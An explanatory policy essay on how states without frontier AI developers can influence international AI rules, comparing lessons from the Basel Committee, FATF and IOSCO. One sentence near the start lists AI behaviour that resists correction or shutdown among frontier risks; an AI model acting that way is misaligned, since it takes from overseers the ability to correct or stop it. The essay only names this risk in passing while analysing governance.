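# How states without frontier AI developers gain influence over international rules for advanced AI

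## Who sets the rules for banks and for frontier AI

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build products on them. Developers in the United States and China make most frontier models, but the risks extend far beyond those two countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists among these risks real help towards chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Every product that uses a model inherits what its developer trained into it, so a flaw introduced in California can affect users in Nairobi.

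Governments such as South Korea's and Canada's therefore have reason to want a say in the rules for an industry based mostly in other countries. Finance provides about fifty years of evidence on how to get one, compared with only a few years for AI. Since the 1970s, groups of regulators have written common rules for banks, securities markets and the fight against money laundering, and states outside these groups have tried to join them, change their rules or resist those rules.

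### Rules without legal force

A standard-setting body is a group of national authorities that agrees on common rules, which each authority then applies at home. The main one for banks is the Basel Committee. Under its *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force. The committee relies on its members' commitments to put each standard into their domestic rules by an agreed date and to let other members review the result. Lawyers use the term "soft law" for agreed rules that are not legally binding and depend on peer review, reputation or market pressure.

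International banking rules are mainly soft law, meaning non-binding standards, whereas trade and foreign investment run mainly on binding international law. The legal scholar Matteo Ortino gives practical reasons for this in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance*. Finance is technical and changes fast, and specialists can write and revise soft law without the formalities of a treaty. But a country that departs from a standard breaks no law, so domestic interests often win during implementation.

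Even so, soft law does become binding, most commonly when a national regulator writes an international standard into its own rulebook. The standard is then ordinary law for banks in that country.

A second route is through third parties. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. When it updated them in October 2026, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau told American financial institutions to consider FATF's stance on those countries when reviewing their obligations and risk policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF has no power over a bank in New York, but the bank's regulator does, and customers in a listed country may then face slower or more expensive payments.

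The third route is the everyday relationship between a supervisor and the firms it licenses. Schwab and colleagues found that this already operates in AI governance. Five of the 101 AI governance documents they collected come from the financial sector. None of the five is a statute, but the researchers classed 15 of the 21 provisions in them as enforceable, because a firm that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next meeting. One expert reviewer went further, saying that a bank risks its licence if it disregards a 2026 guidance note from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates. In all these cases, a body with real power over the firm backs the soft rule, and without that backing soft law is mostly advice.

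Rule-makers are states that shape international rules, while rule-takers apply rules that others shaped. Ortino argues that the Basel standards suit the advanced economies of the committee's "real rule-making members", and that the committee failed to consult the developing and emerging economies outside it. The Basel Committee's own history gives a more favourable account, in which supervisors from outside the founding group helped to draft a 1996 report on cross-border banking and the 1997 core principles of supervision. The two accounts are compatible because those texts concern bank supervision in general, while Ortino's criticism applies most strongly to the detailed standards. His wording also implies that some members have more influence than others, so membership alone does not make a rule-taker a rule-maker.

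### Three financial standard-setters

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision decides how much capital and how many liquid assets banks should hold. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten rich economies founded it at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt disrupted currency and banking markets. Its members are now 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its 1988 accord set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets of 8%, and virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted it, including non-members. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the committee added liquidity rules, one of which requires banks to hold enough liquid assets to get through 30 days of stress. Members decide by consensus, and an oversight group of central bank governors and heads of supervision endorses the major decisions. Members also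 review one another's compliance. Between 2012 and 2016 they reviewed every member jurisdiction's rules on risk-based capital, and many jurisdictions brought their rules closer to the standard during the reviews.

FATF's rules, the 40 Recommendations, cover money laundering and the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. The leaders of the G7 countries and the president of the European Commission set up FATF in July 1989 because they were alarmed by the drug trade, and FATF (1990) recorded that eight more countries were invited for their expertise and different outlook. Under FATF's *Mandate* (2019), a plenary of all members takes decisions by consensus, and every member undergoes a "mutual evaluation", a published peer review of its laws and how well they work in practice. Poor results can lead to a public listing. According to FATF (2026), a country on the grey list has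 committed to fix its weaknesses by set dates under increased monitoring; in June 2026 Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined that list and Algeria and Namibia left it. The black list is for serious cases, at present Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF calls on other countries to respond to these with measures ranging from closer checks on customers to countermeasures. FATF has 40 members according to Mongolbank's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, a page from Mongolia's central bank, while its wider network of regional bodies includes more than 200 jurisdictions. Most jurisdictions subject to its standards therefore have no vote of their own on them.

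The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is the association of regulators who oversee markets in shares, bonds and other securities. Its stated aims are to protect investors, keep markets fair and efficient, and reduce risks to the financial system as a whole. Eleven agencies from North and South America created it from an older inter-American association at a meeting in Quito in April 1983, and regulators from France, Indonesia, Korea and the United Kingdom joined the next year, according to *International organizations* by KNF, the Polish supervisor. Its membership is far wider than Basel's. *The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO)*, by the Indian regulator SEBI, reports that members come from more than 100 jurisdictions with over 95% of the world's securities markets, and that a much smaller board governs the organisation and sets its standards.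 Outside bodies do part of the checking. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use IOSCO's principles when they assess a country's financial sector, according to iComply, a compliance-software company.

### Who decides about frontier AI

Frontier AI has no body of this kind. Developers make most of the important decisions, and they make them early. Schwab and colleagues give the example of whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children. The developer determines this through its choice of training data and safety tuning, before a regulator in any other country has a product to examine.

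The governments of the United States and China come next, because they can license or tax the companies on their territory, or order them to change course. Some American law comes from individual states, such as California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Schwab and colleagues also cite the analyst Anton Leicht's view that no international instrument can bind a federal government that treats control of domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. Chatham House, the London research institute, adds that the two superpowers dominate investment, data and computing power as well as the models, which limits what others can attempt.

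The European Union has no frontier developer of its own, but through its AI Act it places duties on companies that offer powerful models in its market. Beyond that there are a few international processes, nearly all of them voluntary:

- the AI summits, a series of meetings at which governments and companies issue declarations and pledges;
- the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 launched in 2023 to agree guidance for developers of the most advanced systems;
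- the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government testing bodies compare methods;
- the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI of 2024, a treaty, and so binding on the states that choose to ratify it.

None of the four can give a developer an order.

Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model using at least 10^26 computing operations in total, the threshold in the California statute. They applied this test as of 30 July 2026, using published outside estimates of training compute. A frontier state is one that hosts such a developer, currently the United States and China, and every other state is a non-frontier state. This dividing line is practical because a frontier state can regulate at the point when a developer sets a model's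 capabilities, while a non-frontier state has to govern models made elsewhere by companies it can neither license nor tax.

"Middle power" is a looser term, used here for a non-frontier state with enough market, technology or diplomatic weight to matter to others, and for the EU when it acts as a bloc. Schwab and colleagues apply the label to all twenty jurisdictions in their sample, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. They chose position rather than wealth as the criterion, partly because a list of the richest economies would leave out countries with some of the most demanding draft laws.

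France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but both are estimated to fall short of 10^26 operations. One large training run could change that. A French model could cross the threshold and still be well behind the best, though, because the number in the statute stays fixed while the state of the art advances.

Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, which develops Google's leading models, has its head office in London. Schwab and colleagues include Britain among their twenty without treating it as a special case. It passes the test for a frontier state if the developer is DeepMind, but not if it is Google, whose headquarters are in California. The second reading seems better, since the parent company controls the money and the computing power. Still, a British government has more influence over a laboratory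 in London than most governments have over any frontier developer, so the successes of British AI policy may not carry over to Korea or Canada.

### How far the comparison goes

Banking and frontier AI are both technical and fast-moving, so Ortino's reasons for preferring soft law in finance apply to AI too. The weakness that accompanied soft law in finance also applies. By his account, regulators before 2008 understood the markets too poorly and relied on the banks' own assessments of risk, and Basel's standards ended up contributing to the crisis. AI developers today are usually the first to see a safety problem in their models, and they can choose whether to report it.

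Banking and frontier AI can both cause harm across borders, and a few states dominate each field. Until 2007, the Anglo-American approach to regulation was the model for international banking standards. Power over frontier AI is even more concentrated, and the two states that hold it are rivals, whereas Britain and the United States were not.

The first difference between banking and frontier AI is what each state can offer in negotiations. Every member of the Basel Committee has banks to regulate, so it can accept limits on its own banks in exchange for limits on other members' banks. One purpose of the 1988 accord was to remove the competitive advantage of lax capital rules. Host countries also had a role, since the committee's first agreement, in 1975, divided the supervision of foreign branches between the bank's home authority and the local one. A state without a frontier developer has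 no developer of its own to limit in exchange, and a foreign company can sell access to a model over the internet without opening a local branch that the state could inspect. If an AI committee weighed candidates as Basel does, by the importance of their national industry, only two states would have an obvious claim to a seat. Lessons from Basel therefore apply to a country like Korea only to the extent that it has something else the frontier states want.

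Finance also had committees with settled mandates, and AI has none, though that difference may not be permanent. A scholarly note on the *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* traces the organisation to one short paragraph in the declaration of the G7's Paris summit. FATF operated under temporary mandates for three decades before its ministers made its mandate open-ended. Some researchers at Chatham House, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, expect real coordination on AI only after a cross-border crisis, and only where it can build on existing institutions. The Basel Committee's origin in the Herstatt bank failure fits that expectation. IOSCO's origin fits it less well, since IOSCO began when a regional association opened its membership to the rest of the world.

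The gap in authority is harder to close. Officials on the Basel Committee can commit their institutions, and those institutions can discipline banks. Most of their nearest counterparts in AI cannot discipline anyone. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample have created a body to evaluate AI models, but only the EU's AI Office has powers to act on the results. AI also has no equivalent yet of the 8% ratio, a single number that every authority could check. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Korea's threshold is 10^26, with two further conditions, so a model between the two thresholds can face the EU's strictest duties and none of Korea's.

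## Choosing what to aim for and how to tell if it worked

A government that wants influence over frontier AI has to choose its aim. It can seek rules on development, which cover how companies train, test and secure models before release. It can seek rules on deployment, which cover how banks, hospitals, ministries and online platforms use finished models. Or, instead of rules, it can seek access and benefits such as chips, data centres and affordable use of the best models.

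A state's aim determines whose consent it needs. Korea's financial supervisor can tell Korean banks how to use AI without asking anyone abroad. A state that wants access to advanced AI needs a willing seller, and often permission from the seller's government. A state that wants to change how AI is developed in San Francisco or Beijing needs either the company's cooperation or an order from a state with frontier developers.

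Development and deployment rules overlap when a condition on selling a model forces a company to change how it trains the model. Suppose a country bars from its market any model that gives useful help with biological weapons. The law formally covers sales, but a company that needs the market and can't afford to build a separate model for it has to change its training. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), counts such laws as attempts to regulate development. That seems right, since legislators pass them to change the training.

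The argument for putting access first is that most countries will not get the benefits of AI by default. Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed that countries without their own frontier models will take on the risks and miss most of the gains. Building everything at home is unrealistic, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises against trying.

Access may require a state to forgo other partnerships, however. According to Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), Washington has reportedly warned partner countries that they cannot belong both to Pax Silica, its coalition on chips and minerals, and to the AI cooperation organisation that China founded with 29 countries in July 2026. A supplier can also withdraw access, as happened in the June 2026 suspension.

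### Leicht's case against seeking development rules

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, addresses his argument to AI safety advocates, meaning the funders, researchers and campaigners who worry most about catastrophic risks. Many of them hope to use middle powers to put pressure on American developers. He thinks this is ineffective and harmful.

His main example of failure is the EU's AI Act. He accepts that the safety chapter of its Code of Practice, which tells developers how to meet their duties, is effective. But he expects enforcement to give way as soon as it becomes a real burden, because a developer can then ask the US administration for help. He also doubts that the Act's transparency rules add much to what California already requires.

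He thinks even less of the campaign for "red lines" at the United Nations, or agreed bans on the most dangerous capabilities or uses, because they could not bind an unwilling United States. He gives more credit to two safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, for being honest in their proposal about what real pressure would take. He says middle powers would have to threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure that an ally depends on. He thinks it would be impossible to persuade them to do this, because the plan has no way out once it starts and any participant could gain by deserting the others.

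Leicht also thinks the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, succeeded because mid-level officials settled the details before the subject attracted much political attention. By the time opposition grew, companies had built their compliance systems around the law. Presidents and prime ministers, by contrast, are already involved in AI policy, and Washington watches for any foreign attempt to direct American technology companies. He does not expect a Democratic administration to welcome such attempts either.

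The damage Leicht describes is mostly to credibility. In the United States, opponents can dismiss a safety proposal as European-style regulation. In the middle powers, ministers meet advocates who want to use the country's limited bargaining power for a benefit the whole world would share. Those advocates then have less influence on questions where they could help, such as defences against AI-assisted crime or the effect of automation on wages and tax revenue. He wants them to work on those questions instead. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the matching case to governments, arguing that these countries can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their own economies and public services.

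The claim that outside pressure fails is better supported than the claim that it does harm. EU enforcement has been delayed repeatedly, although the collapse he predicts under American pressure is still a forecast. He concedes that the most damaging perception, that the movement is trying to regulate American business behind voters' backs, has not yet spread. His evidence also concerns a campaigning movement. A foreign ministry that asks for safety tests in its own country's interest does not start with the same reputation, so asking may do much less harm to Korea or Canada than to an advocacy group.

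Leicht concedes that countries with strong positions in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage, although he says using it would be "economically suicidal". He also accepts that middle powers might affect AI development if they first became strong by pursuing their own interests.

### What states can do without permission

Schwab and colleagues tested part of this debate by reading what twenty jurisdictions had adopted. Only 22% of the provisions they found are in binding law, and most of the provisions concern the use of AI, through procurement, public administration, online platforms or finance. They conclude that these states have "already made the pivot" that Leicht recommends. This supports his argument more than it refutes it, but it makes his advice largely redundant for legislatures, though it may still be useful to campaigners.

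The more useful part of Schwab and colleagues' reply lists gaps that a state can close alone. A duty to report serious AI incidents, for example, needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for staying silent. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions impose no such duty of their own, and only three provisions in the collection state both a deadline and a consequence. Nearly 70% of absolute prohibitions include no way of detecting a breach. Dubai's financial free zone had a similar gap in two prohibitions from 2023, and its data-protection commissioner has since added a certification scheme to make them work, which required no foreign government's agreement.

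Such repairs improve deployment rules, but they can help change a model only indirectly. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal under which a country would record serious incidents using the harm categories in the EU's Code of Practice and share them with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from a developer, restrict a model or order its withdrawal. A country without enforcement powers could then give evidence to an authority that has them. The drawback is that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda and the methods.

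Cyrus Hodes, founder of AI Safety Connect, proposes a slower route to influence over development, which he calls "convergence through practice". As Schwab and colleagues summarise it, voluntary commitments become shared assessments and common standards, and eventually market expectations that work like regulation. This could happen through government purchasing. If several large economies require the same test results from anyone who sells AI to their ministries, developers in any country have a reason to run those tests. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline already specifies the evidence a supplier must produce, and Japanese firms tend to treat ministry guidance as an instruction.

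This resembles the way soft law came to bind banks, except that a buyer takes the place of the supervisor. It is plausible for testing and documentation but less so for changes to the model itself, because a developer may be able to satisfy a buyer with extra paperwork. The same problem affects how far EU rules spread abroad. Hodes is also unsure about the outcome. He opens his essay, which Thakur (2026) posted as *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided*, by asking whether rivalry between the great powers is weakening the new institutions before they are firmly established.

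Another reply to Leicht is that the rivalry gives other countries a role. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) compares South Korea, Singapore and India, and argues that when the great powers cannot verify each other's capabilities or promises, a technically able third country can certify and mediate between them. That would give a middle power something both frontier states need, but only if those states want a verified agreement and prefer an intermediary to direct talks. The White House has already taken steps to set up a government-to-government hotline with China for reporting incidents.

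### When developers ask for binding rules

Leicht's argument assumes that developers will resist costly safety rules and ask Washington to protect them. In late 2026 some of them were asking for rules instead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for American legislation. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The essay, published on 30 November, proposes:

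- mandatory risk assessments;
- outside testing and auditing;
- evaluators who work inside the companies;
- speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without restraint;
- wider measures to control the pace of frontier development.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or release. On the same day, two founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new threshold.

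A developer that wants a rule has less reason to press its government to oppose a foreign country that asks for the same rule. Amodei reports that Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. If Canada asked the company to let Canadian experts join that programme, the added burden would be modest. A competitor that had made no such commitment would find the request harder to meet.

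However, Amodei was writing to Congress. His earlier three-step plan, from September, gives "democratic governments" a part in setting the pace of AI, but it leaves coordination with China to the United States and keeps American export controls in place. He also rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, so he offers no support to a middle power that wants one.

The reaction in Washington was mostly cool. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. That description fits the politicians better than the industry, since Altman had endorsed the September essay within hours. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, had already told CBS News that fears about AI were becoming "a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Companies signed a voluntary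 accord at the White House on 29 September, but Congress had passed no new law by early December. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a better chance of legislation after Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may still resist.

Sacks called the November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to their own advantage. He argued that a large developer with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while a small company that adapts models for business customers cannot. Karpf (2026) had raised a related suspicion in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

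The charge is strong if the rules cover everyone, but much weaker if they apply only above a high threshold, as California's do. VandeHei and Allen point out that such an exemption has a drawback, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that users can download and strip of their safeguards. Countries like France and Canada have their own reason to look closely at such rules, because a rule designed around today's leaders could hold back challengers like Mistral and Cohere.

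Still, a self-interested request can be a good one. For a government deciding what to ask for, some development rules are now easier for some developers to accept, whether Amodei's motive is safety or market share.

### When pressure works

Leverage is something a state can give, withhold or do that changes what a frontier state or developer prefers to do. Whether it works depends on one comparison made by the target and another made by the state using the leverage.

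The target compares the cost of conceding with the expected cost of refusing. Let C be the cost of conceding, H the harm it would suffer if the threat were carried out, and p the probability it gives to that happening. It yields if

C < p × H.

If the target refuses, the state that made the threat must either carry it out or back down. Carrying it out could hurt the state itself, for example through lost trade, while backing down may lead others to ignore its next demand. The threat is credible only if carrying it out would hurt the state less than backing down. If the target knows it would hurt the state more, the target sets p close to zero, and then even an enormous H has little effect.

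Suppose, with invented figures, that a mid-sized country asks a developer to let the country's testing institute examine each new model for six weeks before release. The delay would cost the developer $30 million. The country threatens to exclude the developer from government contracts worth $100 million in profit if it refuses. Switching to a weaker supplier would cost the country $20 million, but backing down would cost it $40 million because other suppliers would stop taking its conditions seriously, so the threat is credible. The developer puts the chance of exclusion at 80%. It concedes because refusing has an expected cost of $80 million, compared with $30 million for the delay.

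Now suppose the US government hints that it would respond to exclusion with a tariff costing the country 60, and the country thinks there is an even chance of this. Excluding the developer now has an expected cost of 50 (the original 20 plus half of 60), which is more than the 40 for backing down. The developer works this out and lowers its estimate of the chance of exclusion to 10%, not zero, because it may have misjudged the country. It now refuses the country's request, though the contracts are worth as much as before. The last row of the table shows the result if the country instead asks for a week of testing that fits the developer's existing schedule.

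| Invented case | Cost of conceding | Harm if excluded | Estimated chance | Expected cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Six weeks, no US reaction | 30 | 100 | 80% | 80 | Developer concedes |
| Six weeks, US tariff likely | 30 | 100 | 10% | 10 | Developer refuses |
| One week, US tariff likely | 5 | 100 | 10% | 10 | Developer concedes |

The middle row shows Leicht's objection in numbers. American retaliation can work by making the threat too damaging for the country that issued it, even if the developer's side of the calculation stays the same. The bottom row shows why the developers' calls for rules matter. A country with little leverage can still obtain things that a developer is already partly willing to give.

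The same reasoning applies to chips. A country that makes essential parts or machines could do great harm by withholding them, but doing so would wreck one of its own best industries, so few people would believe the threat in normal times. A country that expects ruin anyway loses little more by acting, which is why Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, calls Dutch or EU export controls on the chip-machine maker ASML "an appealing desperation move".

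The same comparison applies to offers, because a target that refuses one loses the benefit. A developer that can grant a request alone will usually be an easier target than a government. Chatham House argues that the United States, as home to many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to constrain them, so Washington would give up a lot by agreeing to a binding limit. A week of testing, by contrast, takes up a little of one company's staff time.

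### Five conditions for calling it influence

Influence is a change in a rule, or in conduct under it, that would not have happened without the state's action. Governments have a strong incentive to claim influence, and five conditions make their claims easier to check.

1. **A baseline.** This is the rule or practice before the state acted. If the state was trying to stop a proposal, the baseline is the proposal, since success would leave the existing rule unchanged.
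2. **A stated request.** The state asked for something specific before the change occurred. Otherwise it can pick any welcome event afterwards and take credit.
3. **A change in text.** A law, standard, licence, contract or company policy moved towards the request.
4. **A change in conduct.** Someone then acted differently, for example by delaying a release, running a test or shipping chips.
5. **A plausible counterfactual.** There is good reason to think the change would not have come anyway. Successive drafts, accounts from negotiators and comparison with countries that did not ask can all help.

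A case that meets every condition except the fourth shows only that a state influenced a document. That influence may be worth having, but it leaves the risk unchanged.

The United Arab Emirates offers better evidence of influence than most cases. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on imports of advanced chips. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* recounts how the Emirates, which had money to buy chips and energy to run them, negotiated a deal that those limits would have prevented, and the Trump administration rescinded the limits. By November 2025 builders were working on a Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). The case therefore includes a baseline, a request, a change in text and at least some change in conduct. It is less clear that the Emirates caused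 the change. Leicht notes that parts of the new administration wanted to sell more American AI abroad in any case, so the tiers might have gone without the Emirates, though perhaps later. The deal also gained the Emirates access to chips without making any model safer.

Attending a summit does not by itself meet any of the conditions. Global Partners Digital (2026) found the programme of the 2026 summit in India so broad and fragmented that participants struggled to build a coalition around anything. Participation is also a poor guide to what governments do at home. In Schwab and colleagues' index, Switzerland scores 8.5 out of 10 for taking part in international AI governance but has no binding AI provision, while Brazil scores 5.5 and has eighteen. Officials may well learn useful things at these meetings, but that is a separate benefit.

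A state's signature shows that it accepted a text, not that it changed it. Even writing the text may not give a state much influence. South Korea and the Netherlands led a series of summits on military AI that produced an outcome document in 2026, but *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japanese foreign-policy institute JIIA, finds that their influence is limited because major powers have stayed out.

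Praise is even weaker evidence of influence. When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the idea, as VandeHei and Allen report. But no rules or company release schedules changed.

If the United States adopts a frontier AI law in 2027, it will be especially hard to judge whether the law would have passed without foreign pressure. Suppose Canada asks Washington this winter for mandatory outside testing, and Congress enacts it in the autumn. Canada could show that the law changed as it had requested, and developers might change their conduct too. But other causes would be enough to explain the law: Amodei asked for the same thing first, Stanton reports voter discontent over AI in the midterm elections, and Democratic leaders already support a bill. To claim influence, Canada would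 need to point to something narrower, such as a clause that nobody in Washington had proposed before Canadian officials did, giving foreign testing institutes access to the results.

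## Getting a seat in Basel, FATF and IOSCO

Officials who see a draft early can propose changes before negotiators settle the main bargains. In finance, members of the committee that writes a draft usually see it first, so governments outside these committees spent years trying to join them.

The three bodies have admitted new members in very different ways. The Basel Committee invited fourteen jurisdictions within three months in 2009, after similar requests had failed for years. FATF examines candidates one at a time. IOSCO accepts nearly every securities regulator, but for most of its history a small inner committee did the important drafting.

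### Basel before the crisis

In 2008 the Basel Committee had members from thirteen countries: the G7 states, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Many other countries applied its rules without a say in them. India, for example, adopted the first Basel accord in 1992. In *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting* (2019), Andrew Walter, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, reports that the committee often defended its narrow membership by arguing that countries whose firms dominated global finance deserved a privileged position. He finds this unconvincing, partly because bank regulation affects growth and poverty in countries where most of the world's people live.

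Developing countries' requests for more influence achieved very little before the financial crisis. In November 2000, experts from eleven emerging countries formed a group to offer an alternative to the G7's view of financial reform, but their report the next year had little impact. At a United Nations conference in Monterrey in 2002, more than fifty heads of state and two hundred ministers agreed that the Basel Committee and similar bodies should review their membership so that developing countries could participate adequately. The committee still had no developing-country member when the crisis began, as Griffith-Jones (2009) notes in *Perspectives on the Governance of Global Financial Regulation*, a paper for Commonwealth finance ministers.

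During the negotiations on the second Basel accord in the early 2000s, a group of Asia-Pacific central banks also floated a rival committee, an "Asian Basel", with support from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. Walter credits the personal diplomacy of Andrew Crockett with heading off the plan. Crockett ran the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' own bank, which hosts the Basel Committee. The bank also opened offices in Hong Kong and Mexico. It had already admitted China and several other emerging economies as members in 1996, but none of this gave them a seat on the committee that wrote the rules.

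The threat was probably too weak to achieve more. Walter argues that an Asian committee that included Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore would have plenty of expertise, but that countries with less capable regulators would outnumber those four. Investors and banks would trust the committee's standards less, and its members would lose the chance to learn from American and European supervisors.

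### The two rounds of 2009

The leaders of the G20, a group of large advanced and emerging economies, held their first summit in Washington in November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. They declared that the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had created to coordinate financial standard-setters, "must expand urgently to a broader membership of emerging economies". They also told the other major standard-setting bodies to review their membership promptly.

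Basel's response came in two rounds:

- In March 2009, the Basel Committee (2009) invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia.
- In June, the Basel Committee invited Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, the G20 countries still outside, together with Hong Kong and Singapore.

Every country accepted at once. Membership grew from 13 jurisdictions to 27, and the European Union, which takes part in its own right, brings the present total to 28.

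The Financial Stability Forum opened to the rest of the G20 in the same week as Basel's first round (Financial Stability Forum, 2009) and soon became the Financial Stability Board. The G7 countries and Brazil, Russia, India and China received three seats each, Korea two and Indonesia one. Unlike the old forum, the Board required members to implement international standards, accept peer reviews and, from January 2010, undergo an assessment by the IMF and the World Bank every five years.

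Of the fourteen jurisdictions invited to join the Basel Committee in 2009, twelve belonged to the G20 and the other two were major financial centres. A country with excellent bank supervisors but no place in the G20 had no comparable route to membership. Chile, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were still only observers when Walter wrote in 2019.

### Why the crisis succeeded where requests had failed

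The case for wider membership was much the same in 2008 as it had been at Monterrey, but the position of the existing members had changed. In explaining this change, the political scientist Eric Helleiner puts most weight on the United States in *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board?* (2010). American voters wanted tighter rules for banks, but tightening them at home alone would have put American banks at a disadvantage. US officials therefore wanted other countries to tighten their rules at the same time, which required those countries' agreement.

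Emerging economies had already shown that they could make international standards less effective. After the Asian crisis of 1997–98, the G7 wanted the IMF and the World Bank to check whether countries followed the new financial standards. Developing countries insisted that the checks be voluntary and that governments be able to block publication of the results. They also stopped a G7 attempt to make IMF loans depend on compliance. By September 2008, 126 countries had completed or started an assessment, but China, Indonesia, Argentina and the United States had not. The G7 could only hope that investors would reward countries that complied, and Helleiner judges that this pressure was quite weak.

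The emerging economies, for their part, wanted to join so that they could monitor American and European supervisors, because bad regulation in the United States and Europe was now damaging other countries. In the 1990s, the G7 had worried about the same problem from Asia and Latin America.

The Basel Committee itself also faced a threat, from the G20. If the leaders and their new Financial Stability Board took over the reform of banking rules, a committee without China or Brazil might have little part in it. *Basel Committee extends membership to G-20*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, suggested that the June round could be seen partly as a defensive step to avoid being left behind. This is an outside interpretation rather than an account from the meeting, but the committee's chairman, Nout Wellink, publicly linked the first round to the G20's call. The timing also fits, since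 IOSCO's inner committee, the Financial Stability Forum and the Basel Committee all invited new members before the leaders met again in April.

So the crisis and the G20 together explain the opening better than the threat of an Asian rival does. By 2009, shutting out the large emerging economies would have harmed the existing members much more than it had in 2002. The new members had done fairly little at Basel to gain admission. Korea had belonged to the G20 since 1999, when the group was only a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and ten years later that membership brought it seats in the specialised committees.

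### Why the new members did not want more

When Walter asked officials from emerging-country members whether their neighbours should be allowed to join, they usually said no, even though their own countries had resented being excluded. They preferred membership based on the G20, with regional consultative groups for other countries.

Part of the reason is status, since a seat is worth less if everyone has one. Walter thinks learning matters more. Officials from Indonesia told him they gained a lot from working groups and peer reviews, even on subjects well beyond their country's present needs, such as the clearing of complex derivatives. Members would learn less in a larger committee with a smaller share of experienced regulators.

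His evidence comes from off-the-record conversations with current and former officials, who have an interest in defending a group they belong to. Still, it is consistent with the fact that no country has joined since the expansion. The expansion also took away the outsiders' strongest allies, because India and Brazil had much less reason to complain about closed membership after 2009.

Some officials from large emerging economies supported a compromise in which countries outside the G20 would hold seats in rotation, as the elected members of the UN Security Council do. That would give smaller states a turn without making the committee much bigger. Others complained that the regional groups were too one-way, with Basel officials mostly explaining what they had already done.

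### FATF: entry by examination

FATF has a written procedure for joining, but a candidate should first be "strategically important", according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway. U4 says FATF judges this by factors such as population, the size of the economy and the development of the banking sector. A small country may therefore never get to apply, even if its laws are exemplary.

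For a country that does, FATF sets out these steps:

1. A minister commits the country in writing to FATF's recommendations, to a mutual evaluation and its follow-up reports, and to active participation.
2. FATF's president leads a high-level visit to ministers, members of parliament and the relevant authorities. The visitors judge whether the country could pass an evaluation and reach a satisfactory level of legal compliance within three years.
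3. The plenary considers their report and may invite the country to attend as an observer. If it does not, it can appoint a contact group to work with the country until it is ready.
4. The country undergoes the evaluation, and the plenary then decides whether to admit it.

The visitors pay particular attention to five recommendations. A country must criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, and require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Most candidates need new legislation to meet some of these recommendations, and then inspectors, prosecutors and a financial intelligence unit to implement them.

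FATF has added members slowly. South Africa and Russia joined in June 2003 after positive evaluations, bringing the total to 31 countries and territories, according to the *FATF Plenary Report* (2003) from BFSB, the financial services board of the Bahamas. FATF now lists 38, having added China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Korea, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, or about one every three years. The European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council bring the full membership to 40.

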